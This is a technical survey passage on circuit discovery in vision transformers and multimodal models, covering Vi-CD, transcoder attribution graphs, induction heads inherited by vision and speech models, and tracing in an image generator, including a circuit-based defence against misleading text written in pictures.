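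Few visual tasks are as sharply defined as choosing between "Mary" and "John". A model could recognise a zebra, for example, using its stripes, its mane and the dry grass around it. Judging whether two objects match, as in Lepori and colleagues' work, is a more precise task, and so is counting. *Counting Circuits* (2026) patched activations between 100 pairs of synthetic pictures in a model that answers questions about images, and found that 43 of the model's 784 attention heads mattered for counting. But the paper calls isolating a complete circuit intractable in models this large, partly because they have backup heads.

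### Searching for edges with Vi-CD

Żukowska and colleagues' method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), applies ACDC's edge-by-edge search to one image class at a time. For the zebra class, for example, the clean inputs are 128 photographs that the model correctly classifies as zebras, and the corrupted inputs are the same photographs with the zebra removed by inpainting. An edge stays in the circuit only if corrupting it noticeably changes the logit difference for "zebra".

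ViT-Base has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, so a graph with separate query, key and value nodes would again have 32,491 edges. Vi-CD gives all the heads in a layer one shared input node, which cuts the total to 2,041.

In a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet labels, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200, classified images of their class almost perfectly. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, which can be most of the graph. EAP was hardly better than removing edges at random. Gradients in vision transformers are known to be noisy, which may explain why these gradient-based methods did much worse.

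The accuracy test is lenient, however, because it uses only pictures of the target class. A circuit that labeled every picture "zebra" would get a perfect score on the zebra test. Two other results suggest that the circuits are more specific. Similar classes have similar circuits. The circuit for Pembroke corgis, for example, overlaps much more with the one for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers. And merging the circuits of two classes produced a circuit that could tell the classes apart without further training.

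### Defending against misleading text

Words in a picture can cause CLIP to misclassify it. If someone writes "orange" across a photograph of a dog, the model may classify the dog as an orange. This behaviour suits circuit search unusually well because the same photograph with and without the text makes a natural pair of inputs.

Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuits behind 13 such words in OpenCLIP. For each component in a circuit, they averaged the difference that the text makes to its output, which gives a direction v. They then removed some of that direction from the component's output h:

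h ← h − α max(0, c) v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

Here α sets the strength, and the maximum ensures that the method only ever removes the direction and never adds it. The averages before and after this change were:

| Text in the picture | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
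| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The team reports each result at the strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so the low attack success partly reflects that choice. The drop in clean accuracy is more informative. It is just over one percentage point in the first two cases but seven points for text along the border, which the team suggests corrupts the picture more intrusively.

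The choice of edges matters. Changing the same number of edges outside the circuit didn't stop the attacks until the model's accuracy had fallen badly, and in some settings it made them more successful. Changing only edges into the early layers was often enough to stop the attacks, so the model seems to route written words separately from an early stage. However, the tests covered only words the team had already searched for, and a practical defence would have to handle any word.

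A second experiment shows why random controls are useful. The model had to match pictures to captions, some of which contained an added word for something dangerous. It wrongly chose altered captions 11.7% of the time. Steering with the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced this to about 5%. Steering with random edges also reduced it, to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

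### What Vi-CD misses

The circuits vary with the photographs used to find them. When the team repeated the search with other pictures of the same class, the two circuits shared 60 to 80% of their combined edges. This overlap is somewhat higher than what Bhaskar and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but Vi-CD chooses from far fewer edges. Across repeated searches, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least nine runs out of ten.

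Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as real redundancy in the model, but note that small early differences in a search can compound. Using more pictures made the circuits more consistent. The least stable edges were those that start at attention heads, which move information between image patches.

The shared input node would also prevent Vi-CD from identifying K-composition. Applied to START A B C A, Vi-CD could show that the previous-token head affects attention in the second layer, but not which head in that layer receives the signal, or whether the signal reaches that head's queries, keys or values.

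Vi-CD also takes a lot of compute, since it has to test each edge at least once, and the team has not yet scaled it to the largest models. It has mostly been applied to classification, and tasks such as locating a described object remain largely unexplored.

### Circuits made of visual features

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built circuits from features instead of heads and MLPs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labels). People then labelled about 6,600 of the features. Early features mostly responded to things like colours and lines, and later ones to object parts and whole objects. Middle-layer features were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the gap between two objects, or to a vanishing point.

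The residual replacement model represents the vision transformer as a graph of these features. An edge from feature u to feature d in the next layer has an estimated importance of:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u − u′)

Here m is the logit of the class minus the average logit, and u′ is the typical activation of u. The formula estimates how much the class score would fall if u returned to its typical value and only the route through d responded. The search picks the k most important features in the last layer, then the k features in the layer before with the strongest edges to those already chosen, and repeats this step back to the first layer.

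Averaging over image patches makes this about 200 times faster, so one picture takes a few seconds. Correcting the noisy gradients raised the circuits' faithfulness by up to 1.6 times. Averaged over circuit sizes, faithfulness was 94.1% in the label-trained model, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP, compared with 27 to 30% for random sets of features. The links between features have weaker support, because ablating a circuit's features in one layer reduced its later features by about 54%, but the same test on random circuits gave a reduction of 31 to 36%.

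For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit starts with features for green. A feature for round shapes appears at layer 6 and one for round fruit at layer 8. At layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape. For a picture of a freight car, the circuit includes features for graffiti as well as for wheels and containers, which suggests the model has learned to use graffiti as a shortcut. Kim and colleagues removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes. The model's score for telling pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

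The method bypasses attention heads and MLPs, so it can't show which of them turned "round" and "green" into "Granny Smith". Some edges may not involve any processing. Many of the strongest edges connect features that point in nearly the same direction, as expected if the residual stream simply carried the information forward.

### Reading connections from the weights

A circuit for one picture might not describe what the model does in general. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use cross-layer transcoders to build a more general circuit. Each feature writes in certain directions and reads in another, and the overlap between them gives a connection strength that doesn't depend on any picture. But features that hardly ever occur together can overlap by accident, so the team multiplies the strength by how often both are active:

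weight(s → t) = P(s and t both active) × (what s writes · what t reads)

The correction makes the circuit depend on a collection of images after all, and it makes a large difference. For 50 ImageNet classes, the team ablated the ten concepts that each measure ranked highest. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22% with the corrected weights, but only to 48% with the uncorrected ones. The same ablation reduced accuracy from 70% to 44% in a model trained on labels and from 76% to 62% in DINO.

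These circuits can reveal the background cues that Vi-CD's inpainting hides. In a dataset where water birds usually appear on water, a classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48% of water birds shown on land. Chen and colleagues compared the circuits for land and water backgrounds and removed the features that appeared in only one of them. Accuracy on water birds on land rose to 71%, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing features from ordinary sparse autoencoders in the same way raised accuracy on water birds on land only to 53%. But *Inside the Visual Mind* (2026) reports a 48.2% improvement on the same dataset with sparse autoencoders and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts. The method for choosing which concepts to edit may therefore matter as much as the kind of feature.

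The weight formula has no term for attention, so it can link "fur" to "dog" without showing how information about fur reached the image patch or class token where "dog" became active. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their features mainly capture what MLPs do.

### From fire to anger

These circuits all end at something visible, but in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) ask how a model can recognise an abstract idea such as anger. They hypothesise that it relies on what linguists call metonymy, in which a concrete thing conventionally stands for an idea, as fire does for anger. They collected nearly 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract words and trained transcoders on the MLPs of CLIP and DINOv2.

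To find the important features, they trace positive contributions back from the logit. The logit starts with a score of 1, and every node divides its score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

score(s) = Σₜ score(t) × A(s → t) / (sum of all positive contributions to t)

A(s → t) is the contribution of s to t. If the logit for "angry" receives 3 from an upset face and 1 from fire, the face gets a score of 0.75 and the fire 0.25. Each then divides its score among its inputs.

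In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes had the largest share in every layer, but the share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas grew with depth. CLIP processed icons that spell out a word by a different route, from strokes to lettering to the answer. This is consistent with Żukowska and colleagues' finding that written words have their own pathway. The shift to text features was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

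The labels warrant some caution because almost any path will look sensible. A language model listed each icon's contents, and the team named each feature after the listed items that its activity correlated with. In any one icon, a feature can therefore only have labels for things on that icon's list. Three people checked 300 of the strongest links. They classed 45.6% as metonymy and 74.6% as having some specific relation to the abstract word, compared with 22.9% for deliberately mismatched pairs.

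Word association in the training captions is also an unlikely explanation for the links, because a concept's importance in a circuit had a correlation of only about 0.07 with how strongly the captions associate it with the abstract word. The model could still have learned the links from what the pictures themselves tend to show.

Ding and colleagues then added noise to the features on the strongest paths. Fairly strong noise on features that carried half of the total score reduced the probability of the right word about sevenfold. The same noise on random features had a far smaller effect. But the circuit isn't sufficient by itself, because the team also had to keep 3 to 4% of the active features outside it to restore nearly the full logit. Icons are also much simpler than photographs, so a model may handle an angry face in a photograph of a crowd differently.

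### Does pruning make circuits simpler?

Pruning can remove 70% of a vision transformer's weights with only a small loss of accuracy if the model is trained further afterward. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether having fewer connections makes the model easier to explain.

Removing weights made the model's MLPs more modular by one measure. Zhang calculated how cleanly the weights of each MLP split into separate groups, compared with shuffled copies of the same weights. This modularity score rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

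But the circuits for individual classes did not shrink. Zhang trained a mask to find a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about one class, with every other node held at its average. These nodes are finer than Vi-CD's and include single MLP neurons. Across 100 classes, the circuits contained an average of 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes in the original model and 15.6 to 15.9% in the pruned ones. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

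Normalisation scales up whatever remains after an ablation, so a few nodes can make up for many missing ones, and pruned circuits look smaller than they are. Zhang prevented this by never letting the normalisation divide by less than it does in the full model. Zhang also compared circuits that agreed equally well with their own models, measuring agreement on equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the class. A circuit that always gave the same answer would therefore fail, whereas it would pass Vi-CD's accuracy test.

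The circuits seem to contain the weights each class depends on. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored only those in one class's original circuit. Over all 100 classes, this recovered 93% of the log-probability the class had lost, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42%. Pruning reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

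On simple tasks, small language models trained with sparse weights from the start have circuits with about 16 times fewer edges than those of dense models. Zhang hypothesises that a model can organise its computation around sparse weights if they are sparse during training, but not if they are pruned afterwards. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. Both models in the study learned from ImageNet labels.

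### What each kind of circuit explains

| Circuit | Made of | What it explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vi-CD | Heads, MLPs and edges | Which connections a class depends on | What they carry, and which head receives it |
| Residual replacement model | Features in the residual stream | How visual features build up to a label in one picture | Which heads and MLPs combine them |
| Cross-layer transcoder circuit | Features that replace MLPs | Which concepts the model tends to link | How attention moves them between image patches |
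| Abstract-concept circuit | Features that replace MLPs | Which concrete cues support an abstract word | Much of what happens outside simple icons |
| Zhang's class circuit | Individual activations | Which parts of the model a class needs | What those parts represent |

In the freight car example, a feature circuit can reveal that the model relies on graffiti, but the residual replacement model can't attribute the graffiti feature to particular heads. Vi-CD's nodes have no labels, so it can't reveal this reliance, though it can show which connections to change in the original model.

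None of these circuits explains why one image patch attends to another. Zhang's nodes include each head's query, key and value separately, but the circuit doesn't show how the nodes connect. Vi-CD includes edges but combines the queries, keys and values of a whole layer. A search that kept both kinds of detail would have to cover all 32,491 edges in ViT-Base, about 16 times as many as Vi-CD covers. Bhaskar and colleagues ran ACDC on a graph that size for GPT-2 small in 5.2 hours, so the search should be feasible for a few carefully chosen tasks. Each pass would take more computation, though, because an image has 196 patches, more than the number of tokens in a short sentence.

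## Tracing circuits in models that combine text with images or sound

A model that answers questions about pictures usually consists of an image encoder, often a vision transformer, attached to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a small network called a projector maps these into the space of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes them alongside the words of the prompt. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, which Yang and colleagues studied, the encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and pools the results into 256 image tokens, which enter a language model with 34 layers.

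Sound can enter the language model in the same way. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) studies speech recognisers in which each vector that reaches the language model covers a tenth of a second. Other speech models convert a recording into discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much like text.

The encoder mixes information between image patches over many layers before the language model receives the image tokens. Researchers can therefore trace how the language model uses an image token without learning how the encoder produced it, and most of them have so far traced only the language model.

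### An induction circuit for two kinds of input

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial data with two kinds of input, one standing in for text and the other for images. Each item is a noisy copy of its class's prototype:

x = (μ + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

Here μ is the prototype, η is random noise and ε, usually 0.1, sets how much items of the same class differ. The transformer first learned from the text-like input alone. It received eight items, each followed by a label, and then had to label a new item. In the second stage, a projector added the image-like input, so each example consisted of a text-like item, an image-like item and their shared label. The tests used either new classes or shuffled labels, so the transformer could not rely on memorised labels.

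After training on 8,192 classes of text-like items in the first stage, the model needed only 256 classes of image-like items in the second to learn well from its context. Huang and colleagues argue that this is because the circuit for finding and copying a label already exists, so the projector only has to turn the new items into vectors that the circuit can match.

Intact models labelled 97.0% of the new items correctly. Knocking out the previous-token head reduced this to 19.9%, and knocking out the induction head reduced it to 6.2%, about what guessing among the 16 possible labels would give.

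The models' accuracy correlated most strongly with attention to the previous token in the first stage (0.72) and with attention from the query to the correct label in the second (0.70). The previous-token heads changed little in the second stage. Multimodal training therefore seems to have refined the matching rather than built a new circuit. Rotary embeddings made both heads' attention more diffuse, and models that used them needed more varied data.

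The text-like input had no built-in advantage. When the researchers trained a model on both inputs from scratch, the variety of the image-like items mattered more, probably because each label came directly after the image-like item, so a previous-token head at the label would attend to that item. Which input the circuit relies on therefore depends on training order and prompt layout.

The encoder still limits what the circuit can do. With real pictures of handwritten characters, the model learned better from its context when the encoder was better at telling the characters apart. Even a perfect induction head can't match two pictures if the encoder's vectors don't show that they belong together.

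### Heads inherited from the language model

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same circuit in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 576 attention heads. The task was to label a picture after seeing two labelled examples. They ranked the heads in this model and in the text-only Qwen2.5-3B, for which they replaced the example pictures with the names of the objects. Seven of the multimodal model's top ten previous-token heads were among the text model's top 20, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. The evidence that the induction heads are inherited is less clear, because they report this overlap for both kinds of head in the main text but only for previous-token heads in the appendix.

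Knocking out the top five previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 74% to 65%. Knocking out the top five induction heads lowered it to 58%, and knocking out all ten to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The test used only 50 questions, so each figure has a standard error of six or seven percentage points, and the smallest drop could be chance. The test also didn't include knocking out random heads for comparison, so some of the damage might come from removing any five heads. Some might also come from heads that double as function-vector heads, which earlier work on text had to exclude.

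During 500 steps of further training on the task, attention to the previous token barely changed, while attention to the answers rose together with accuracy. The model always answered with a label from the prompt, so it improved only by choosing the right label more often, as in the small transformers.

Stronger evidence of inheritance comes from heads that find the relevant picture among several. For the word "zebra", such a head attends to the picture that contains a zebra. This is less specific than induction, because the head doesn't have to find what came after a match. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, compared two families of models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, which have different image encoders and training data but use the same language model at each size. They identified the 100 heads in each model, out of 1,152, that best picked out the right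 picture. The larger pair of models had 86 of these heads in common, and the smaller pair had 80. Two random sets of 100 would share about nine. The language model apparently determines which heads pick out the right picture, almost regardless of the image encoder.

One of these heads alone chose the right picture from ten candidates 79 to 84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP. Park and colleagues also ranked heads by how well a small trained network could identify the right picture from each head's output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing heads from this shared group hurt the models' answers most consistently. Many of the other heads attend to the right picture but pass on little that the model needs.

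However, *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that only some of Gemma3-12B's strongest text-retrieval heads were already among the strongest before vision-language training.

### Induction heads that read speech

Fedorchenko and Alumäe train only the projector in their speech recognisers. The encoder, taken from the speech recognition model Whisper, and the language model keep their original weights. Any attention head in the language model that reads the speech must therefore be using an ability it learned from text.

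Their explanation is that the speech acts as a rough first copy of the transcript. The vectors for a spoken word are similar enough to those for its text token that an induction head can match them. After the model writes a word, the head finds that word in the speech and attends to the speech that follows, which contains the next word to write.

To test this, they ranked heads using repeated random text tokens and then blocked the top ten from attending to the speech. The table gives the share of words that each recogniser got wrong, with ranges over three training runs:

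| Language model | Intact | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

The comparison with random heads makes this better causal evidence than the test on Qwen2.5-VL. But the recognisers built on Llama and Ministral still got more than 90% of words right, so other heads must process the speech too. The effect was larger in Gemma, which may be partly because Gemma has fewer heads, so ten make up a larger share of its total (about 5%).

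The study also found that ablation can overstate a head's importance. In Llama, blocking one head in layer 8 raised the error rate to 45–56%, but blocking it together with a second head in that layer raised it to only 3.8–7.2%. The two heads read the same values and write them in nearly opposite directions, so blocking one leaves the other's output uncancelled.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) examines SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B whose weights were trained further on a mixture of text and speech tokens. The model had to read a written sentence aloud after receiving one or more examples of written sentences paired with their recordings. Unlike image patches, speech tokens can match one another exactly.

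The researchers ranked heads by prefix matching separately on speech and text, and the two top-50 lists shared 25 heads. Ablating the top 50 for either speech or text caused a large drop in performance, while ablating 50 random heads had only a small effect. The abstract says the ability was completely removed, but the results section reports only a substantial drop. Ablating just the 25 speech-specific heads caused a similar drop, and ablating the 25 text-specific heads caused a smaller one. The speech-specific heads may have formed during speech training, or they may be older heads that happened to suit speech.

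How much a multimodal model inherits from its language model may depend on how much training changes that language model, but inherited heads can remain useful even when it changes. *Inherited Heads* (2026) tested heads chosen using text alone for their role in tracking who is speaking. In Qwen2-Audio, whose language model was trained jointly with the audio part, these heads worked almost as well as heads chosen using audio.

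### Attribution graphs for pictures

Knowing that a head attends to a picture does not show what information it retrieves. To investigate this, Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP in Gemma-3-4B's language model and built attribution graphs for prompts with pictures.

One prompt paired a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". In the graph, features for planets in general lead to more specific ones and finally to a feature for both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. Features that combine visual and verbal meaning mostly appear from about layer 20. The planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. To test the graph, the team suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated features for Earth taken from another graph. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth.

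This supports the proposed path, but the researchers judged such tests by inspecting individual outputs and reported no success rate. They also ran the tests with transcoders in place of the original MLPs, so the original model might respond differently. As with text, the method freezes attention, so it can't explain why a word attends to a particular image token.

Much also depends on human judgement. Experts chose features by hand from graphs that usually contain up to 2,000 of them, then grouped them by hand. To label the features, they used general collections of images and, for some prompts, 20 to 100 extra pictures related to the one they were tracing. The extra pictures can make a label too narrow. If most of the examples show sea otters, a feature for any wet, brown animal may look like a sea otter feature.

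Gemma's answer for a picture of a six-fingered hand is that there are five fingers. Yang and colleagues found a path in the graph from a visual feature for hands to features for five and then to the answer, but no feature for six. The language model apparently gives the usual number of fingers instead of counting them.

The graph can't show whether the encoder failed to record the sixth finger or the language model failed to use that information. The team leans towards the encoder, partly because features for groups of three objects were active on another prompt, so the language model can represent some counts. They examined the encoder only with attention rollout, whose heat maps sometimes missed the relevant part of the picture. Training a classifier to predict the number of fingers from the 256 image tokens would be a more direct test. If it succeeded, the information would have reached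 the language model.

### Visual grounding and hallucination

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own transcoders for the same model, with 40,960 features per layer. They wanted to know which parts of a picture led the model to use a particular word in a caption. Their score for a word's logit y is:

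S = Σ (feature's activation) × (feature's output direction · ∇y)

The sum runs over features and layers, and ∇y is the gradient of the logit with respect to each MLP's output. Adding up the contributions at each image patch gives a map of the picture. The team then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how much less likely the word became. In their examples, removing the patches chosen with transcoders had a larger effect than removing those chosen with sparse autoencoders. They show the results as a set of pictures and give no average over a test set, so it isn't clear how typical the examples are.

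A control experiment paired questions like "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs. Removing the highest-scoring patches barely changed the answer. This is a useful check that the method doesn't find visual evidence where there is none, though a method that chose patches at random would also pass.

They also asked whether the shape of a circuit reveals a hallucination, meaning an answer that the picture doesn't support. GPT-5 labelled 150 of Gemma's responses, 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. A simple classifier then predicted these labels from five properties of each graph, such as how far information travelled between tokens and how evenly activity was spread over features. It scored 0.68, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 for random guesses in the same test. The hallucinated answers had slightly more local and concentrated graphs, with information travelling 64 tokens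 on average, compared with 70 in correct answers.

This classifier depends less on human selection than Yang and colleagues' circuits do, because it needs no feature labels. That may be an advantage, since the features were hard to tie to single concepts. Only four of the 40,960 features responded to just one token, and about half responded to between 21 and 100. But a feature that responds to many tokens can still have a single meaning, as a feature for colours should respond to every colour word. Damianos and colleagues don't say whether their circuit traces freeze attention.

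Their maps assume that an image token mainly describes the part of the picture it came from. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, give some reason to doubt this. They used activation patching inside the image encoder, corrupting the picture and then restoring one vector at a time. In CLIP, the size of a vector's effect had a correlation of only 0.062 with how much its image patch overlapped the object named in the text. For "the lady with the blue shirt", some of the most influential vectors came from outside the box around the woman. Correlations in six larger models were also below 0.1.

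The result is preliminary, because restoring any one of an object's image patches may do little even if the encoder relies on the object. But the result fits earlier evidence that some vision transformers store information about the whole image in background patches. If so, a graph could correctly trace a word to an image token whose information came from elsewhere in the image. Tracing features from the pixels through the encoder and into the language model would resolve this, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

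### Tracing an image generator

Attribution graphs can also trace information from words to pictures. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Its first 19 blocks process text and image tokens with separate weights but let them exchange information through attention. The team trained transcoders for both kinds of token in the first 16 of these blocks. Each graph explains the activity of only one feature at one step.

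For 20 features of the image, text supplied 89.9% of the traced influence in the first step and 5.4% in the last. Some of this drop is inevitable because the image begins as noise, but an intervention also suggested that text matters more early on. Suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

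The most careful test concerned colour. Asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. The graph for a "red" feature showed the words "stop sign" increasing its activity and the word "white" reducing it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three others, which they chose in several ways. A person who didn't know which method had produced each picture then judged 240 pictures per method:

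| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and three most distinctive of the prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Using the graph produced the right colour more often than using features that are often active with red, but the difference was not statistically significant. The main benefit of the graph was that it destroyed fewer objects. But when the target was a blue strawberry, the strawberry disappeared in all 30 pictures, perhaps because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. A related model, FLUX.1[dev], gave similar results, with an AI model as the judge.

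This is a stronger test than changing Mars to Earth because it includes blind judgements and compares different ways to choose the features. Human selection still mattered, since the team inspected about 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find its case studies and picked the three features from the graph by hand. The team kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked, which reduces the risk of reporting only successes.

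For image features, other features account for only 46% of the activity that a typical simplified graph is meant to explain, and errors account for 30%. For text features, other features account for 84%. The graphs freeze attention and leave out the last three blocks with separate weights and the 38 blocks after them, so a traced feature may have effects on the picture that the graphs don't explain. They also start from vectors that a separate text encoder has computed from the prompt, so they don't explain that encoder, just as the Gemma graphs don't explain the image encoder.
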